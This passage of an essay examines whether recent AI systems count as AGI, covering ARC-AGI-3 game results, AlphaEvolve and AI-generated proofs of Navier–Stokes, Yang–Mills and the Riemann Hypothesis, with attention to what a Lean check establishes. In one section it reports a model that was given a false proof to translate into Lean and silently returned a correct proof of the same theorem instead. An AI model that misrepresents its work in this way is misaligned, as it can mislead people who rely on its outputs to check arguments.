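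A low number of actions also doesn't amount to high intelligence by Chollet's 2019 formula. The action count measures how much experience a system needed in the game, but not how much relevant knowledge it started with. Astra may be more like the expert than the novice in the example above. Chollet wrote that such tests should not be used to compare systems that have more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. The games avoid words and cultural symbols for this reason, but a model could still have learned a lot about games in general. ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI trained it on similar games.

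The way Astra played is more informative than its score. It invented a compact notation for each game to record positions, rules and plans. In a separate trial, the testers let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs for finding routes, for combat, for the guards' patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. In Chollet's terms, the trained network was acting as an intelligent system and producing skill programs. Textbooks contain methods for searching mazes, but Astra had to discover the rules of this game before it could apply any.

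This is strong evidence against a version of the difference claim in which AGI finds new programs for new tasks and trained networks can't. It doesn't count against Deutsch's version, because every puzzle has one correct output and every game has a fixed way to win. A player who changed goals partway through, as in Deutsch's chess example, would score badly. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the games test, but this means discovering what counts as winning, and the standard prompt at release already stated that the model's goal was to win.

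### Whether the puzzles measure generality

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test so closely tied to one type of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles and not general intelligence. Chollet was aware of this problem in 2019. He speculated that a machine with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a few demonstrations, but he said this might prove entirely wrong and that nobody had yet established whether ARC scores predicted anything else.

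Later history gives the test some support. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 first rose sharply when reasoning models appeared, and these models also turned out to be much more useful for programming. But the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet co-wrote, argued that reasoning models were reliable only in fields where they had plenty of knowledge and where a computer could check the answers, and gave this as a key reason they fell short of AGI. If so, a model could do very well on ARC-AGI-2 without being able to reason equally well about everything else.

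Chollet was once much more dismissive of language models. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls a podcast in which he called them a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. In its report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation describes a "step-function change" in what the leading models can do and accepts that Astra passes the test ARC-AGI-3 set, but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

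OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less cautious. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he suggests that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI must be able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no set of games could prove that a system can do this.

Chollet's practical criterion for AGI is that it becomes hard to find new tests that untrained people can pass but AI systems can't. Critics might complain that the foundation will always be able to demand another test, but this criterion limits which tests it can demand. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Setting a fair human baseline for those will be much harder than setting one for a maze.

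## AI systems in mathematics and science

Deutsch accepted Altman's quantum gravity test on 24 September 2025. TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* relates that Altman's host in Berlin, Mathias Döpfner, surprised him by putting Deutsch on live from Oxford. Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the theory physicists want in order to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did this and why it chose the problem.

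The Decoder quotes Deutsch as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". To pass his test, a system would therefore have to pick a problem, devise a new explanatory theory and account for both. Proving someone else's statement would not be enough.

In the same month, models still mostly assisted researchers. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked GPT-5 for help with one step of a proof. Its first answer was wrong, but after he explained why and they went a few more rounds, it found something that worked. He thought it almost certainly couldn't write the whole paper. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

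Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has promoted a similar test using a known theory. Engineers would train a model only on what people knew before Einstein and see whether it arrived at relativity. According to the website Mentat, Hassabis said that current systems "clearly can't". Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version by training a model on about 22 billion words of pre-1900 text and physics and then giving it experimental results from the period. The model's output included the conclusion that light must consist of disconnected parts, which is close to quantum theory, but also explanations of particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

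This failure is weak evidence about larger models, because Hla's model was small and there is far less text from before 1900 than from today. A success would also be hard to interpret, unless the testers could show that no later physics had leaked into the training data. Still, the Einstein test has an advantage over quantum gravity as a test, because physicists already know the right answer.

### AlphaEvolve

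AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how a language model can find something new without any change to its weights. People give the system a starting program and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs any candidate program and scores it. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It selects some of the best programs so far and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
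2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. Programs that do well go into a store, from which the next prompts draw.

One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are tables of numbers with four rows and four columns. The school method uses four multiplications for each of the 16 entries in the product, or 64 in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. We can treat a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2 × 2 matrices, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

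Saving one multiplication is more useful than it sounds, because the method also works on blocks of larger matrices. A matrix with 1,024 rows allows five levels of blocks:

49⁵ ≈ 282 million

48⁵ ≈ 255 million

The new method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications at this size, but it may not be faster in practice because computers also spend time on additions and moving data.

People chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and supplied a starting program that looked for multiplication methods by gradient descent. AlphaEvolve improved that program until the program found the method with 48 multiplications. The result was new, though a computer could easily check it. In Popper's terms, the language model supplies the guesses and the evaluator supplies the criticism. But the evaluator's standard stays fixed, whereas Deutsch thinks a creative mind must be able to criticise its standards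 too.

### A fluid that speeds up without limit

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, which it considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its total energy stays finite.

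The proof uses a version of the problem in which an outside force can act on the fluid. The equations then amount to this balance at every point:

acceleration = effect of pressure + effect of viscosity + outside force

Anyone can write down a motion that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force needed to produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which isn't allowed. The hard part is finding a motion in which the other terms grow enormously but almost cancel. For example, if the acceleration is 1,000,002 and pressure and viscosity supply 1,000,000, the outside force only has to supply 2. OpenAI's system found a motion for which the force stays smooth even as the speed becomes infinite.

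The official wording of the problem allows such a force. Scientific American explains that many experts imagine the problem without one, and that some may think the proof relies on a loophole. It was unclear whether the method could work without the force.

OpenAI's account is unusually detailed about what its staff and its AI agents each did. The staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and decided to try their new model on all the open ones and a few other problems. They gave separate groups of agents (copies of the model that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet) different versions of each problem. When about 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used another system to pass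 useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof 88 hours after the start. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI announced no solutions to the other Millennium problems that day, but because its staff had moved agents away from them, this is weak evidence of what the system could have done.

The mathematical strategy also had human precedents. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building singular solutions by hand for simpler equations. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, insisted that the key ideas were theirs. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) writes that the machine assembled its strategy from this human programme. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished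 work. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

This case is therefore good evidence that a trained system can complete a very long and difficult argument, but it gives little evidence about whether one can choose problems, because people chose this one and decided when to concentrate on it. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

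### What a Lean check establishes

OpenAI published its proof as a 166-page paper and as 616,000 lines of code in Lean. Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step against basic axioms. If the code passes this check and the theorem stated in it is the one people care about, the theorem is true.

A paper's argument could still be wrong even if its Lean translation passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the school exercise of showing that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a false proof into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. Astra instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x*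 − 1)², and returned a valid proof of the same theorem. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one estimate, for example, the paper's stated bound uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the bound proved in the Lean code uses five and is therefore weaker. For another estimate, the paper and the code give different bounds and different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

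So the theorem is better supported than the explanation that came with it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said only that the problem had "apparently been settled", and described the institute's evaluation as deliberately unhurried. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a singularity can form with no outside force, which would close the loophole. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, the paper depends on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released.

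OpenAI has also put hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in a public repository. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own description, about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean versions. It also cites an argument by Kallel and El Louadi that people need to inspect only a small part of the Lean code, the statements, because the kernel checks the rest. That makes checking a theorem manageable, but it doesn't help anyone understand the proof.

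OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles in any number of dimensions, a disproof of a widely believed limit on the speed of algorithms, and a proof for half of another Millennium problem. That half is whether Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as consistent mathematics. OpenAI kept the Yang–Mills proof private and asked five outside physicists to assess it.

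Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that reviewers declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not released. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI system did an enormous amount of skilled work on a plan that already existed.

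### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to any limit. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis, and released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

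The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was identical to the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already examined. Several separately written programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved, assuming only set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. An error is still conceivable, but these checks are much stricter than the refereeing an ordinary long proof receives.

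Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with specific ideas. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one, a suggestion about the length of a chain of transformations used in the argument. In a footnote, Alpöge concedes that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them may make no sense.

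This goes well beyond filling in routine steps under supervision, since the supervisor couldn't follow some of the decisive steps. It also weakens the view that AI systems only remix existing text. Even if Claude combined known techniques, Deutsch himself objects to calling a new idea "just" a recombination of old ones. By ordinary standards, people now know something they didn't know before, and a trained system did much of the work of discovering it.

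It is less clear whether anyone has a new explanation. Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true. Alpöge has called his code "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out unnecessary. By Deutsch's standard, a good explanation is hard to vary, so an argument with many removable parts is a poor explanation. But mathematicians' own first proofs are often clumsy too, and others simplify them later. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute expects that getting from this proof to human understanding will be arduous.

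### Tests for new methods and theories

Two mathematicians had proposed tests that require more than a correct proof. Timothy Gowers observed in August 2026 that AI systems had mostly found counterexamples, by using wide knowledge and exploring paths that people would have thought unpromising. He wanted theorems proved by new and surprising methods that come to seem natural in hindsight. The Navier–Stokes result is still a counterexample, because it shows one fluid motion that breaks down, whereas the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has to cover infinitely many zeros. But nobody can say whether the method will come to seem natural until somebody can explain it.

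Peter Sarnak proposes a stricter test. He would give an AI system no access to outside data or theory, state the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan did, and ask whether it is true. The conjecture, from 1916, is about how fast the numbers in a certain sequence can grow. Sarnak predicts that the system will fail on this and on most other theorems whose proofs depend on a large body of theory, because it won't develop the theory itself.

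None of the results above tests his prediction, because OpenAI's agents could read a copy of the internet and Claude had learned from the mathematical literature. But people would fail Sarnak's test too. Pierre Deligne completed the proof of the Ramanujan conjecture in 1974 using theories that Alexander Grothendieck and others had spent many years building. A lone mathematician with no access to earlier work would probably not have got far. The Einstein test is fairer in this respect, because it would give the machine roughly the knowledge Einstein had.

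Gamburd raises a different concern, about what training rewards. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct, so training a system on its results doesn't reward intelligible arguments. He expects proofs that no one could understand in a lifetime. This supports part of Deutsch's argument, since the training objective is a correct proof, not a good explanation. Good explanations could still arise as a by-product, because finding a unifying idea is often the shortest way to a proof. Engineers could also reward clarity, though people would have to judge it.

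### Discoveries outside mathematics

Science outside mathematics has nothing like Lean, and it can be harder to establish what an AI system contributed. If biologists who have studied an enzyme for years share their findings with a language model, and the model then describes how the enzyme works, it may be unclear how much of that explanation was already in their findings.

The model's explanation may have drawn on something in the findings that the biologists had missed, or it may have restated what they already thought. An experiment can confirm that an enzyme works as described, but finding out who had the idea requires comparing what the biologists gave the model with what the model added. Even if the explanation was the model's own, the case would not be evidence that the model can choose a problem, because the biologists were already working on this one.

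### The claim that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argue in an invited comment, published in *Nature* in 2026, that AI systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Turing's. The four academics do not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. Johnson, in the university's account of their work, cites a Turing test from March 2025 in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. They were right 27 per cent of the time, whereas Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right up to 70 per cent of the time.

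Block would answer that conversation alone doesn't reveal how a system produces its replies. New proofs are better evidence of this than conversation, because nobody could have stored them in advance. Marcus's definition is a bigger problem for the comment, because it requires reliability comparable to a person's. A system that proves a famous theorem after thousands of failed attempts may be very capable without being reliable. In mathematics these failures are easy to miss because a computer can discard them, but in medicine or materials science, somebody has to find the mistakes another way.

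Deutsch could accept every fact in the comment and still reject its conclusion, because he defines general intelligence by creating explanations and choosing motives. The comment is about what systems can do and doesn't require any particular kind of program. If its conclusion is right, anyone who claims that AGI is a different kind of program has to say which ability today's systems still lack, or admit that the claim isn't about abilities.

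### A prediction that could fail

If training cannot produce a program that creates explanations, as Deutsch's answer to Altman implies, then no trained model will choose a deep problem in physics, solve it with a new theory and give a true account of how it did so. A trained model that did all of this would prove him wrong.

The test would be hard to judge. No proof checker can recognise a correct theory of quantum gravity, and the effects that would distinguish rival theories are far too small for present experiments to measure, so physicists would have to decide whether the theory was a good explanation. The story would also need checking, since a language model can write a plausible account of work that it did in some other way. Investigators would have an advantage over historians of science, because a company can keep every message its agents exchange, such as the 2.7 million that the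 Navier–Stokes agents sent.

If a model succeeded, Deutsch could also avoid refutation by saying that it contained the missing idea and so was no longer a product of today's machine learning. To make his prediction testable, he would have to specify beforehand which changes to a model would count as a departure from today's machine learning. Gradient descent on a larger network with better data presumably wouldn't count, while a new theory of creativity written into the code would. His opponents need to be equally specific, because no number of failures can refute the claim that some trained system will eventually succeed.

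The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem could provide evidence sooner. The task is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles, and Witten guesses that a proof is "pretty far off" because there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. A solution wouldn't meet Deutsch's conditions, because people have already chosen the problem and a Lean kernel could check the proof. But if a trained system solved it by developing the missing theory itself, it would be much harder to argue that such systems can only finish what people have begun.
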